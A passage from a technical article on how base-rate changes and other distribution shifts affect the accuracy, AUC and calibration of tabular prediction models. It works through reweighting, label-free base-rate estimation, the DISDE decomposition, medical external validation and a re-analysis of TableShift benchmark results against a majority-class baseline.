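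They recommend log loss and similar scores instead, because these need no cut-off. This advice is sound for comparing two models on the same shifted part, but it doesn't help with comparing one model across two parts, because log loss also changes with the base rate.

### When the features of each outcome change too

All these results depend on P(X|Y) staying fixed. The invented State A and the three versions of State B show what happens when it changes. A model trained in State A predicts a 30% risk of being out of work for people without a degree and 5% for people with one. It flags everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. Because it gives only two probabilities, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy.

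| | State A | B: covariate shift | B: conditional shift | B: label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 84% | 47.5% | 90% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 56% | 84% | 80% |
| Actual rate where the model predicts 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 49% |
| Actual rate where the model predicts 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 11% |

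Under covariate shift, AUC and balanced accuracy fall even though every predicted probability is still correct. Both rise under conditional shift, even though everyone's risk has doubled and the model's probabilities are far too low. AUC can therefore hold steady when a model no longer works, or fall when what the model learned is still true.

The odds correction fails in the same way. The base rate changes by the same amount in all three versions, so r = 2.25 in each, and the correction turns 30% into 49% and 5% into 11%. These are the correct rates under label shift. Under covariate shift, the original predictions were right and the correction makes them wrong. Under conditional shift, the correction helps, but 49% is still well below the actual 60%. *Shift Happens* (2021) adds that even when P(Y|X) stays the same, an imperfect model can do worse on a new mix of people.

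Which pattern to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. van Amsterdam argues that label shift is natural in diagnosis, as in the earlier pneumonia example, and covariate shift in prognosis, where present characteristics lead to a later outcome. If so, AUC should vary less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones when researchers test them in new settings. He checked this with published tests of models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about 8 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). The difference is in the direction he predicted, but only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models. He also notes that in systematic reviews of diagnostic models, TPR and TNR do vary with how common the disease is.

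Most tables in this literature are closer to prognosis. Age and education come before income, and a customer's job comes before the decision to take out a deposit. There is little reason to expect P(X|Y) to stay fixed when researchers split such tables by place or time. Van Amsterdam concludes that if neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X) stays fixed, we can't infer how AUC or calibration will behave.

The Bank data don't fit strict label shift, under which the odds of taking out a deposit would rise by the same factor, 1.93, in every age group. For customers aged 25 and over, the deposit rate should then rise from 11.1% to 19.4%, and it actually rises to 19.0%. This agreement is almost automatic, because these customers make up 98% of the shifted part. For customers under 25, the rate should rise from 18.75% to about 31%, but it rises to 57.3%, which is too far above the prediction to be chance. A real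 model's TPR and TNR could therefore differ between the two parts, and its accuracy could change by more or less than the formula predicts.

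## How can a base-rate change be told apart from other causes of a performance drop?

When the outcomes in the shifted part are known, researchers can score the model on it as if the base rate had stayed the same. They give each positive record the weight p/p′ and each negative record the weight (1 − p)/(1 − p′), where p and p′ are the base rates in the training part and the shifted part. In the Bank Marketing split, the weights are 0.1133/0.1979 = 0.57 for customers who took out a deposit and 0.8867/0.8021 = 1.11 for everyone else. Depositors then make up 11.33% of the total weight, as they do in the training part. These weights work with any score that sums or counts records, such as log loss, precision or F1.

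For accuracy, the weighting comes down to one line. TPR′ and TNR′ are the true positive and true negative rates in the shifted part:

reweighted accuracy = p · TPR′ + (1 − p) · TNR′

Suppose the invented Bank model's rates fall from 40% and 97% in the training part to 30% and 95% in the later months.

training part: 0.1133 × 0.40 + 0.8867 × 0.97 = 0.905

shifted part: 0.1979 × 0.30 + 0.8021 × 0.95 = 0.821

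shifted part, reweighted: 0.1133 × 0.30 + 0.8867 × 0.95 = 0.876

Accuracy falls by 8.4 points. The base-rate change accounts for 5.5 of them, and the other 2.9 remain after reweighting. Apart from sampling error, those 2.9 points can't be due to strict label shift, because it would have left accuracy within each class unchanged, and reweighting would then have brought overall accuracy back to 0.905.

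Researchers could just as well reweight the held-out training records to a base rate of 19.79%. This attributes 4.8 points of the drop to the base rate and leaves 3.6 points for other causes. The two methods give different answers because the model's true positive and true negative rates are further apart in the shifted part, so the same base-rate change lowers accuracy more there. Reporting both results shows how much the attribution depends on which records are reweighted.

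Reweighting doesn't show what caused the remaining drop. The table uses the same three versions of State B and the same model from State A, which flags everyone without a degree as out of work.

| | State A | B: covariate shift | B: conditional shift | B: label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 56% | 84% | 80% |
| Accuracy at State A's base rate | 82% | 52% | 87% | 82% |
| Actual rate where the model predicts 30%, at State A's base rate | 30% | 16% | 40% | 30% |

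Reweighting removes the whole drop under label shift, but under covariate shift it increases the drop from 26 points to 30. Those remaining 30 points are not evidence of a changed relation between degree and work, because that relation is the same in both states.

The last row is a stricter check than accuracy, because reweighted accuracy can return to its old value by chance if accuracy falls in one class and rises in the other. Under strict label shift, reweighting must also return the actual outcome rate at every level of predicted risk to its old value.

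The method also needs enough records of each outcome. The shifted part of German Credit has only four bad loans, and reweighting makes them count for 31% of the score. One more mistake among those four would lower the reweighted accuracy by 7.7 points.

### Estimating the base rate without outcomes

A bank that already uses a model may have to wait months for outcomes. Meanwhile, two methods can estimate the new base rate from the features alone, but both assume strict label shift.

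The confusion-matrix method, which Lipton and colleagues developed for modern classifiers, starts from the share of records that the model classifies as positive. Call this share s′ in the shifted part. It consists of true positives and false positives:

s′ = p′ · TPR + (1 − p′) · FPR

Researchers measure TPR and FPR (1 − TNR) on held-out training records. They can then solve for the unknown base rate:

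p′ = (s′ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the Bank model keeps its original true-positive rate of 40% and false-positive rate of 3%, the share of customers it flags rises from 7.2% to 10.3%. The estimated base rate is then (0.1032 − 0.03) / (0.40 − 0.03) = 0.198, which is correct. Using the share of flagged customers as the estimate would have given about half the true base rate.

The formula fails for a majority-class predictor because its TPR and FPR are equal, which makes the denominator zero. A weak model makes the denominator small, which magnifies chance errors. In Bank's shifted part, which has 4,790 records, the standard error is 0.4 points for s′ and 1.2 points for the estimated base rate. When a model never predicts the rarer outcome, Lipton and colleagues suggest using its predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. They trace the estimator to epidemiologists in 1966, and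 their own contributions include error bounds and tests on images.

Saerens and colleagues, who described the confusion-matrix method as standard in 2002, proposed an alternative based on expectation maximization (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that nobody has observed directly. It works on the predicted probabilities:

1. Start with the base rate of the training part.
2. Apply the odds correction to every prediction in the shifted part, using the current base rate.
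3. Average the corrected predictions, and take the average as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

In the Bank example, the estimate rises from 11.3% to 13.1%, 14.5% and 15.7%, and eventually settles at 19.8%. Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data.

| True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
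| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods pull the estimate towards 50%, the base rate in the training data, and the confusion matrix does so more strongly. Part of the reason may be that Saerens and colleagues counted the network's errors on its own training data, which usually understates its error rate. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by counting errors on held-out records. EM requires the predicted probabilities to be roughly right for the training part.

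On three medical datasets with a true base rate of 20%, EM estimated it at 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, and the confusion-matrix method estimated it at 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. Saerens and colleagues also provide a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed. In the artificial data, the test detected every real change and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without one.

Both methods can go badly wrong when P(X|Y) changes, as the three versions of State B show.

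| | B: covariate shift | B: conditional shift | B: label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share the model flags | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Estimated base rate, by either method | 100% | 10% | 20% |

Under covariate shift, both methods estimate that everyone in State B is out of work. In State A, 60% of unemployed people lack a degree, and the same share of State B's whole population does, so an entirely unemployed population fits the data perfectly. EM's first average is 20%, which happens to be correct, but every later step moves away from it. Under conditional shift, neither method detects that the risk has doubled, and no method that uses only features could, because the features have the same distribution in both states.

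Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label-shift assumption by weighting the training records to the estimated base rate and comparing their features with those in the shifted part. If the features still differ by more than chance, label shift describes the change poorly. The invented states would pass this check in all three versions, because adjusting one base rate is enough to match the share of people with a degree. The check is harder to pass by accident when there are many features, but it still can't detect a pure conditional shift.

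*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption that P(X|Y) stays fixed. It treats each outcome as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change. For example, customers who take out a deposit might include savers of different ages, and younger savers could become more common. P(X|Y) can then change, but only through the mix of subclasses.

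Researchers who split a table themselves usually have the outcomes and can count the base rate. They can still use the label-free estimate to test whether strict label shift describes the split. If the estimate is far from the true base rate, it doesn't.

### Dividing the drop between inputs and outcomes

Cai and colleagues divide the drop between a change in P(X) and a change in P(Y|X). Their method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), has to deal with people who appear in only one part. If a state has no farmers, nobody can measure how accurate the model is for farmers there, so any comparison of P(Y|X) has to rely on the kinds of people found in both parts. DISDE builds a shared distribution that gives most weight to them:

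shared(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are how common the features x are in the training part and in the shifted part. With many features, researchers can't measure these directly, so they train a second classifier to tell from the features which part a record came from. A training record gets more weight the more it looks like a shifted one, and the reverse, with an adjustment if the parts differ in size. Researchers then calculate the model's average error four times:

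1. on the training part,
2. on the training part, weighted to the shared distribution,
3. on the shifted part, weighted to the shared distribution,
4. on the shifted part.

The changes from the first error to the second and from the third to the fourth come from the inputs, since only the mix of people differs. The change from the second to the third comes from P(Y|X), since the mix is the same.

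In the covariate-shift version of State B, 60% of people have no degree, compared with 20% in State A. The formula gives a share of 36% for the shared distribution. The model is wrong for 70% of people without a degree and 5% of people with one, so its error is 18% in State A, 28.4% on the shared distribution whichever state's outcomes are used, and 44% in State B.

| Change in error, in percentage points | B: covariate shift | B: conditional shift | B: label shift |
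|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, State A to shared | +10.4 | 0 | +1.3 |
| P(Y\|X), on the shared distribution | 0 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inputs, shared to State B | +15.6 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total | +26.0 | −2.0 | +2.4 |

DISDE has no separate term for the base rate, because every base-rate change comes from a change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both, which the method already covers. The base rate rises from 10% to 20% in all three columns, but the effects of this rise appear under inputs in the first column and under P(Y|X) in the second.

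A small P(Y|X) term doesn't prove that the relation between X and Y stayed the same. In the label-shift column, the term is only 0.1 points, although the risk for people without a degree rose from 30% to 49%. The term is small because the model's mistakes became rarer for people without a degree and more common for people with one, and these changes almost cancel.

Cai and colleagues point out that researchers can get a base-rate term by putting Y in place of X, so that the weights depend on the outcome instead of the features. For the Bank model whose rates fell to 30% and 95%, this attributes 5.2 points of the drop to the base rate and 3.2 to worse performance within each outcome. This split falls between the two that simple reweighting gives. Because it divides the same 8.4 points as the first division, adding its base-rate term to the first division's input term would count some of the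 drop twice.

The appropriate remedy depends on which term is large. If the first input term is large, the training data already contain the difficult cases, and giving them more weight may help. If the second is large, the model needs data on kinds of people who are rare in the training set. If the P(Y|X) term is large, the model needs new outcomes from the shifted population, or a column that explains the difference. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

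The method needs labelled records from the shifted part, though fewer than it would take to train a new model there. It also needs the two parts to overlap in their features. Researchers have to remove the split attribute first, because if the second classifier can use the state column, it will separate the two states perfectly and leave no shared distribution. Columns such as rent may still separate the states almost as well, and the P(Y|X) term then describes only the few people whose records could come from either state.

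### A model trained on the shifted part

None of these methods shows how well any model could do in the new place. To find out, researchers can train a second model on some of the shifted records and test both models on the rest. Let a be the old model's score on its own population, b its score on the shifted part, and c the new model's score there. Then

a − b = (a − c) + (c − b)

The difference a − c shows how much harder the task is in the new place, and c − b shows how much accuracy the old model loses because it was trained elsewhere. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the model trained in State A is ten points less accurate in State B. Under covariate shift, a model trained in State B does no better, so all ten points come from a harder task. Under conditional shift, the model trained in State B scores four points higher than the one from State A, so only the other six points come from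 a harder task.

A base-rate change can affect both differences. It changes a − c by making accuracy easier or harder for any model to achieve, and it changes c − b by leaving the old model with outdated probabilities. Scoring the old model again after the odds correction helps separate the second effect, because any accuracy the correction recovers didn't require learning a new relation. In the conditional-shift version, the correction recovers no accuracy because it raises the predicted risk of people without a degree only to 49%, just below the cut-off.

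Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison with an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under. It scored 66% on the general population, and a model trained on all ages scored 73%, so at least seven points were recoverable.

The new model is a fair reference only if it has enough training data. In the Africa dataset, a model trained on Ugandans could score worse than the old one just because its training data included only a tenth as many people, which would make c − b negative. Researchers can reduce this problem by retraining the old model on an equally small random sample. The shifted part of German Credit has only 37 borrowers, which is too few for this comparison to work.

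### Patient mix and base-rate error in medicine

Medical researchers have long tested prediction models on patients from other hospitals and later years, which they call external validation. They call a model reproducible if it works on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it works in a different population. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* equates transportability with what machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalization.

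Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed three steps: measure how much the new patients differ from those used to develop the model, measure how well the model performs on the new patients, and interpret that performance in light of the difference. Their example is a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and the result of a D-dimer blood test.

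| | Development data | Validation 1 | Validation 2 | Validation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Have thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Abnormal D-dimer result | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| How well a model can tell them from the development patients (AUC) | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The last row comes from a "membership model" trained to predict which dataset a patient came from. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the two groups are indistinguishable. The base rate alone would have been a poor guide to similarity, because the third validation group has almost the same rate of thrombosis as the development data but quite different patients, while the first has a lower rate and similar patients. Because of that similarity, a good result in the first group mainly shows reproducibility,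 even though the patients come from a separate study.

The membership model uses the outcome as well as the features, so a base-rate change can itself make two groups easier to tell apart. DISDE's second classifier leaves out the outcome. Fitting the membership model with and without the outcome would show how much the outcome helps distinguish the groups.

Debray and colleagues also compare the spread of the model's predictions. When patients vary more, high-risk and low-risk patients are easier to tell apart, so AUC can rise without any improvement in the model. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues address this in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* by standardizing for differences in patient characteristics, so that any remaining difference in AUC reflects how well the model itself generalizes.

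In the second step, a measure called calibration-in-the-large compares the average prediction with the actual outcome rate. It is the number a in

log odds of the outcome = a + log odds predicted by the model

The model predicts the right number of cases overall if a is zero, and too many if a is negative. In the first validation group, the predictions were distributed much as in the development data, but thrombosis was less common (16% compared with 22%). The difference in log odds is −0.39, so a should be about −0.4 or a little lower.

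This measures an error in the predicted base rate, which is different from a change in the base rate. In the covariate-shift version of State B, the model from State A predicts an average risk of 20%, which matches the actual rate, so a is zero although the base rate has doubled. The average prediction rises because more people in State B lack a degree. Under label shift, the model predicts an average of only 11%, and a is 0.81. This is the logarithm of r = 2.25, the factor in the odds correction, so adding a to the log-odds of every prediction makes the same correction, with its size estimated from the outcomes.

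The calibration slope is a multiplier on the predicted log odds. It is 1 when differences between high-risk and low-risk people are as large as the model predicts. In the invented states, the slope stays at 1 under covariate shift and label shift but rises to 1.24 under conditional shift, where the model understates the differences. A slope of 1 doesn't rule out conditional shift, because everyone's odds could have risen by the same factor while the mix of people stayed the same.

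Later guidance, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, also advises measuring how similar the patients are, and notes that most external validations use whatever data are convenient. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that good performance in a new hospital doesn't prove that a model works everywhere, and recommends testing in many places and over time.

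### Which groups changed the average prediction?

*ShapShift*, from J.P. Morgan AI Research, looks for the groups of people that account for a change in a model's average prediction. For instance, a bank's model might now approve more loans because a smaller share of employed applicants have low incomes. The method defines these groups with a small decision tree and, at each branch, compares the share of people who go each way before and after the shift.

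Changing these shares one at a time gives different answers depending on the order, as in the calculation for race and income in Adult. *ShapShift* uses Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over all possible orders. In Adult, this averaging gives about −0.9 points for the change in racial mix and the remaining −5.1 for the change in income rates. The average doesn't show that the sign of the racial mix's effect depends on the order.

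The researchers tested the method on the same 50 pairs of state-years, such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017, for each of the five Folktables tasks, giving 250 shifts in total. For each pair, they trained models on both populations together, then explained the change in the average prediction with a tree that split people into eight groups. On average, less than 6% of the change remained unexplained for each type of model. For a single decision tree, the unexplained share is always zero because the tree's average prediction depends only on how many people reach each leaf.

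In one example, a model predicted who had public health insurance in two mixtures of states, and its average prediction rose from 29% in the first to 35% in the second. The share of disabled people who lived in Alaska fell from 78% to 29%, which contributed 4.2 percentage points to the rise, more than any other change.

These results concern predictions, so the method doesn't need outcomes and can't show whether accuracy fell. The 6% comes from changes in the average prediction within the eight groups, so it isn't an estimate of conditional shift. *ShapShift* can help explain a base-rate change if researchers compare its results with the actual outcomes. If the base rate rises by ten points and the average prediction by four, the groups can account for those four points, and the other six are an error in the predicted base rate.

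### Population changes and recording faults

A model's inputs can also change because the data pipeline breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If a software fault replaces some activity counts with zero, recorded activity also falls, but the cancellation rate stays the same. Someone who saw only the recorded features couldn't tell whether to expect a base-rate change.

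One study tried to estimate a model's current performance without current outcomes. It drew two samples from each of the twelve public TableShift datasets, a reference sample with known outcomes and an evaluation sample whose outcomes were hidden from the estimators. In the mildest of five settings, 40% of the reference sample and 60% of the evaluation sample came from the benchmark's shifted part. In the most extreme, the shares were 0% and 100%, as in an ordinary split. The study then added faults to the evaluation sample, such as missing values and changed category codes.

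The method reproduces the known faults in the reference sample and reweights that sample's records so that the unaffected columns match the evaluation sample. The table shows the average error of the estimated score, in percentage points for accuracy and hundredths for AUC.

| Method of estimating performance | Accuracy, missing values | Accuracy, changed coding | AUC, missing values | AUC, changed coding |
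|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 3.32 | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| Match each new record to an old one and copy its outcome | 5.79 | 5.88 | 8.70 | 9.11 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.54 | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.54 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 2.69 | 2.66 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| Reproduce both | 1.70 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

The first row shows the average error from assuming that performance did not change, which is also the average size of the real change. Reproducing both causes roughly halves the error for accuracy. The test favours the method because the researchers simulated the faults and, in these experiments, gave the method information about all of them.

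The reweighting relies on features, so it misses any base-rate change that the features don't reveal. A second experiment shows signs of this. The researchers estimated how much a model would improve if engineers repaired a fault, then repeated the estimate with weights that also used the evaluation sample's outcomes. When the fault was missing values, adding outcomes cut the error in estimated accuracy gains from 0.47 to 0.27 points, but the error for AUC barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40 hundredths. When the fault was changed coding, the accuracy error fell from 0.39 to 0.25 points, and the AUC error went from 0.31 to 0.32 hundredths. A hidden base-rate change would produce this pattern, because it affects accuracy directly and AUC much less. But outcomes also carry other information about the population, so the pattern may have another cause.

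The music service is a clearer case. The researchers followed its model for twelve weeks, with outcomes arriving 37 days late. Performance fell sharply in week 8, but their estimate didn't show it. The cancellation rate had almost doubled since the week before. Performance fell even without the simulated faults, and the researchers didn't establish why.

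## What do the robustness findings look like once base rates are taken into account?

For every task in TableShift, Gardner and colleagues publish the base rates of both test sets and the accuracy of each method they tried, so readers can compare the benchmark's findings with the scores of a majority-class predictor.

The study covers 19 methods. Four are standard models: a plain neural network (MLP) and the tree-based XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Five are neural networks designed for tables. The other ten are meant to make models more robust. Some use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among populations that resemble the training data. Others are meant to find patterns that hold in every training group, or to protect against a change in the proportions of the outcomes.

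Accuracy on the held-out training records and accuracy on the shifted part correlate at 0.81 across tasks and methods. No method consistently beats the standard tree-based models. No robustness method closes the shift gap, though several appear to narrow it. The gap also tends to be larger where base rates differ more, with a correlation of about 0.7 between its size and the squared difference in base rate.

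### A constant answer on all 15 tasks

The 19 methods don't include a majority-class predictor, but its scores follow from the base rates. The table compares them with CatBoost's, which had the best average result on the shifted parts and wasn't used to choose the splits. The majority-class columns and the changes were calculated from published figures.

| Task | Base rate | Majority-class accuracy | Change | CatBoost accuracy | Change |
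|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 22.4% → 63.6% | 77.6% → 36.4% | −41.2 | 81.4% → 69.0% | −12.4 |
| Home-equity loans | 25.5% → 56.9% | 74.5% → 43.1% | −31.4 | 72.7% → 58.2% | −14.5 |
| Online tutoring | 69.5% → 43.7% | 69.5% → 43.7% | −25.8 | 94.3% → 58.4% | −35.9 |
| College completion | 12.7% → 31.1% | 87.3% → 68.9% | −18.4 | 95.7% → 88.5% | −7.2 |
| Hypertension | 40.2% → 58.4% | 59.8% → 41.6% | −18.2 | 67.0% → 59.9% | −7.1 |
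| Hospital readmission | 41.6% → 49.4% | 58.4% → 50.6% | −7.8 | 65.9% → 61.8% | −4.1 |
| Income | 32.1% → 39.8% | 67.9% → 60.2% | −7.7 | 83.2% → 81.4% | −1.8 |
| Sepsis | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | −6.3 | 98.8% → 92.5% | −6.3 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | 39.8% → 45.6% | 60.2% → 54.4% | −5.8 | 71.0% → 67.4% | −3.6 |
| Childhood lead | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | −5.1 | 97.1% → 92.0% | −5.1 |
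| Voting | 80.4% → 75.4% | 80.4% → 75.4% | −5.0 | 88.3% → 85.5% | −2.8 |
| Diabetes | 12.7% → 17.4% | 87.3% → 82.6% | −4.7 | 87.7% → 83.3% | −4.4 |
| Deaths in hospital | 8.5% → 12.4% | 91.5% → 87.6% | −3.9 | 93.4% → 89.2% | −4.2 |
| Food stamps | 19.1% → 22.0% | 80.9% → 78.0% | −2.9 | 84.9% → 82.5% | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | 3.4% → 5.2% | 96.6% → 94.8% | −1.8 | 97.3% → 96.2% | −1.1 |

The majority-class predictor loses accuracy in all 15 tasks. CatBoost loses less than this predictor in 11 of them, the same amount in two and more in two. For deaths in hospital, the 0.3-point difference is well within sampling error.

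The childhood lead task uses a questionnaire to identify children with high blood lead levels. The training data covers children from better-off households, and the shifted data covers children from poorer ones. All 12 methods that ran on this task had an accuracy of 97.1% on the better-off group and 92.0% on the poorer group, exactly the same as the majority-class predictor. They almost certainly predicted a normal level for nearly every child. If so, they missed nearly all the affected children in both groups, and the 5.1-point gap only measures how much more common high lead levels are in poorer households.

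The sepsis results are much the same. Eleven of 12 methods scored 98.8% on the unshifted part and 92.5% on the shifted part, where LightGBM did slightly better, at 92.8%. For deaths in hospital, 11 of 17 methods matched the majority-class predictor to the first decimal place, and only the three tree-based models clearly beat it.

In the home-equity task, eight of 12 methods also matched the accuracy of a constant answer. Gardner and colleagues list a shift gap of 22.6 points for this task, which corresponds to LightGBM's fall in accuracy from 64.7% to 42.1%. LightGBM was less accurate than a constant answer in both parts of the split, so this gap is poor evidence that useful patterns stopped working.

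CatBoost's lead over the majority-class predictor grows in many shifted parts. In the public insurance task, which holds out people with disabilities, the lead rises from 3.8 to 32.6 points. This comparison makes CatBoost look better than it is, because the majority-class predictor predicts "no" for everyone, based on the training part, while most people in the shifted part have public insurance. Predicting "yes" for everyone in the shifted part would be right 63.6% of the time, only 5.4 points below CatBoost.

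The more common outcome also switches in the home-equity, tutoring and hypertension tasks. In their shifted parts, CatBoost is only 1.3 to 2.1 points more accurate than always predicting the outcome that is more common there. This is a harsh standard, because nobody could know in advance which outcome that would be, but the small margin shows that the model predicts little about individual people or answers in those parts.

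### Where base rates explain little

The tutoring task has the largest gap in the benchmark, and Gardner and colleagues name it among the outliers with the largest base-rate changes. Yet the base rate can explain very little of its gap. CatBoost was right about 94.3% of the students' answers in the training part, which means that it must have been good at recognizing both correct and incorrect ones. Even if it recognized every correct answer, its true negative rate was at least

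(0.943 − 0.695) / 0.305 = 81%

The two rates therefore differed by at most 19 points in the direction that would lower accuracy. Under strict label shift, the most accuracy it could lose is

0.258 × 0.19 = 0.049

or about five points. CatBoost lost 35.9. At least 31 points must come from worse performance on correct answers, incorrect answers or both at the ten new schools. Some of this may reflect new students as well as new schools, but that doesn't make the loss a base-rate effect.

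For income, the change in base rate may explain nearly all of the lost accuracy. The standard models and the neural networks for tables lose between 0.7 and 2.9 points in New England, where the majority-class predictor loses 7.7 points. Suppose that CatBoost found 70% of high earners and correctly classified 89.5% of everyone else, which would give its accuracy of 83.2% in the training part. If both rates stayed the same in New England, accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, close to the 1.8 points that CatBoost actually lost. The true rates might differ from these, but the published accuracy could occur even if income patterns in New England were the same.

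In the food stamps task, it is more likely that something besides the base rate contributed to the drop in accuracy. A model with a true positive rate of 42% and a true negative rate of 95% would have roughly CatBoost's accuracy in the training part. The change in base rate would lower that model's accuracy by 1.5 points, while CatBoost lost 2.4. Differences in state rules could account for some of the remaining 0.9 points.

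### A correlation that a constant answer also produces

Gardner and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.81 that improving a model on familiar data is likely to improve it on unfamiliar data. But most of this correlation could come from differences between the tasks. The majority-class predictor has no skill to carry over from one part to the other, yet its scores on the two parts correlate at 0.84 across the 15 tasks. It scores highly on both parts when the outcome is rare, as with sepsis, and poorly on both when the outcome is common, as with hospital readmission.

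Testing their conclusion requires comparing methods on the same task. The conclusion holds up well in the college task, where methods range from 87.9% to 95.7% accuracy on familiar colleges, and those that do better there generally do better on the held-out types too. It fails in the home-equity task, where CatBoost and the plain neural network were slightly less accurate than the majority-class predictor in the training part but 15 and 11 points more accurate in the shifted part. In the childhood lead task, the methods perform too similarly to test the conclusion.

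### Do robustness methods narrow the gap?

Gardner and colleagues find weak evidence that several robustness methods reduce the gap, and observe that these methods do so by lowering accuracy on the training part. But the averages being compared don't cover the same tasks. The tutoring data have about 700 training schools, too many for methods that treat each school as a separate group, so those methods have no result for this task, which has the largest loss. The comparison changes when the task is left out for the standard models too.

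| Method | Average gap as published | Average gap without the tutoring task |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| MLP | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| XGBoost | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DANN | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| CORAL | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| VREx | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Majority-class predictor | not included | 6.4 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published accuracies for nine tasks. Group DRO trains a neural network to do well on the training group where it performs worst. DANN and CORAL are designed to make the network represent all training groups alike, and VREx penalizes differences in error between them. On the same nine tasks, none of these methods has a smaller gap than the plain neural network, and CatBoost has the smallest gap of all. The robustness methods appeared to have an advantage because their results didn't include the hardest task.

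VREx scores almost the same as a majority-class predictor, which always gives the most common answer. VREx averages 78.6% in the training part and 72.0% in the shifted part, while the majority-class predictor averages 78.9% and 72.5%. On diabetes, food stamps, hospital readmission and voting, the two have identical scores.

The methods designed for changes in outcome proportions did no better. One of them applies group DRO with positives and negatives as the two groups. On public insurance, it scored 77.6% and 36.4%, again the same as a constant answer. TableShift gives these methods no information about the shifted part, and the training data alone can't show whether the base rate will rise or fall. A model that expects more positives will do better if it rises and worse if it falls.

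### Why the constant answer always loses

If a base-rate change were equally likely to raise or lower the majority-class predictor's accuracy, the chance of it falling in all 15 tasks would be only about 1 in 33,000. In the seven splits that Singh and colleagues chose in advance, the predictor's accuracy rose in four and fell in three.

One reason for the difference is that TableShift often holds out people at higher risk. Its shifted parts include poorer children, people with disabilities, overweight people in the hypertension task, and patients who have already spent two days in intensive care. Testing models on these groups is useful because medical studies and surveys often miss them. But when an outcome is rare in the training part, always predicting "no" is almost always less accurate on a higher-risk group.

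Keeping only splits that reduce accuracy has a similar effect. Consider a model that finds 40% of positives and correctly rejects 97% of negatives. In a region where the base rate is five points higher than in the training data, the model loses 2.9 points of accuracy, and the split passes the benchmark's one-point threshold. Where the base rate is five points lower, the model gains 2.9 points and the split is excluded. Searching all the regions for the largest drop further favors those with higher base rates. The published results don't show how many splits the researchers rejected, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

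The correlation of 0.7 between gaps and base-rate differences is therefore partly built into the benchmark and partly a result of arithmetic. The majority-class predictor's gap equals the difference in base rate, so its correlation with the squared difference is 0.97. Many of the methods predict the same class for nearly everyone on some tasks, which brings their correlation closer to 0.97.

Gardner and colleagues also report that accuracy in the training part and the squared base-rate difference together explain 99% of the variance in shifted accuracy. The figure is probably this high because of how they measured variance. A regression on XGBoost's 15 results explains about 77% of the variance around the average accuracy, but 99% if variance is measured from zero, as some statistical software does for a regression without an intercept. Measured that way, a regression would appear to explain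 most of the variance in any set of accuracies well above zero.

The 19 methods give well over 200 results, but there are only 15 base-rate differences, one for each task, so adding more methods doesn't solve the problem of having few tasks. The public insurance task alone accounts for about 60% of the variation in the squared differences, so the regression depends heavily on one comparison between people with and without disabilities. The published list of squared differences swaps the values for diabetes and hypertension.

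### WhyShift and changes in P(Y|X)

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, introduced WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark for studying why accuracy drops. It covers income, change of address and public insurance in US census data, as well as taxi journeys and road accidents. The researchers trained 22 methods with about 200 settings each, then used DISDE to divide the best XGBoost model's drop in accuracy between a change in inputs and a change in P(Y|X). They highlight seven cases.

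| Task | Training part → shifted part | Drop, in points | Share of drop from P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
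| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
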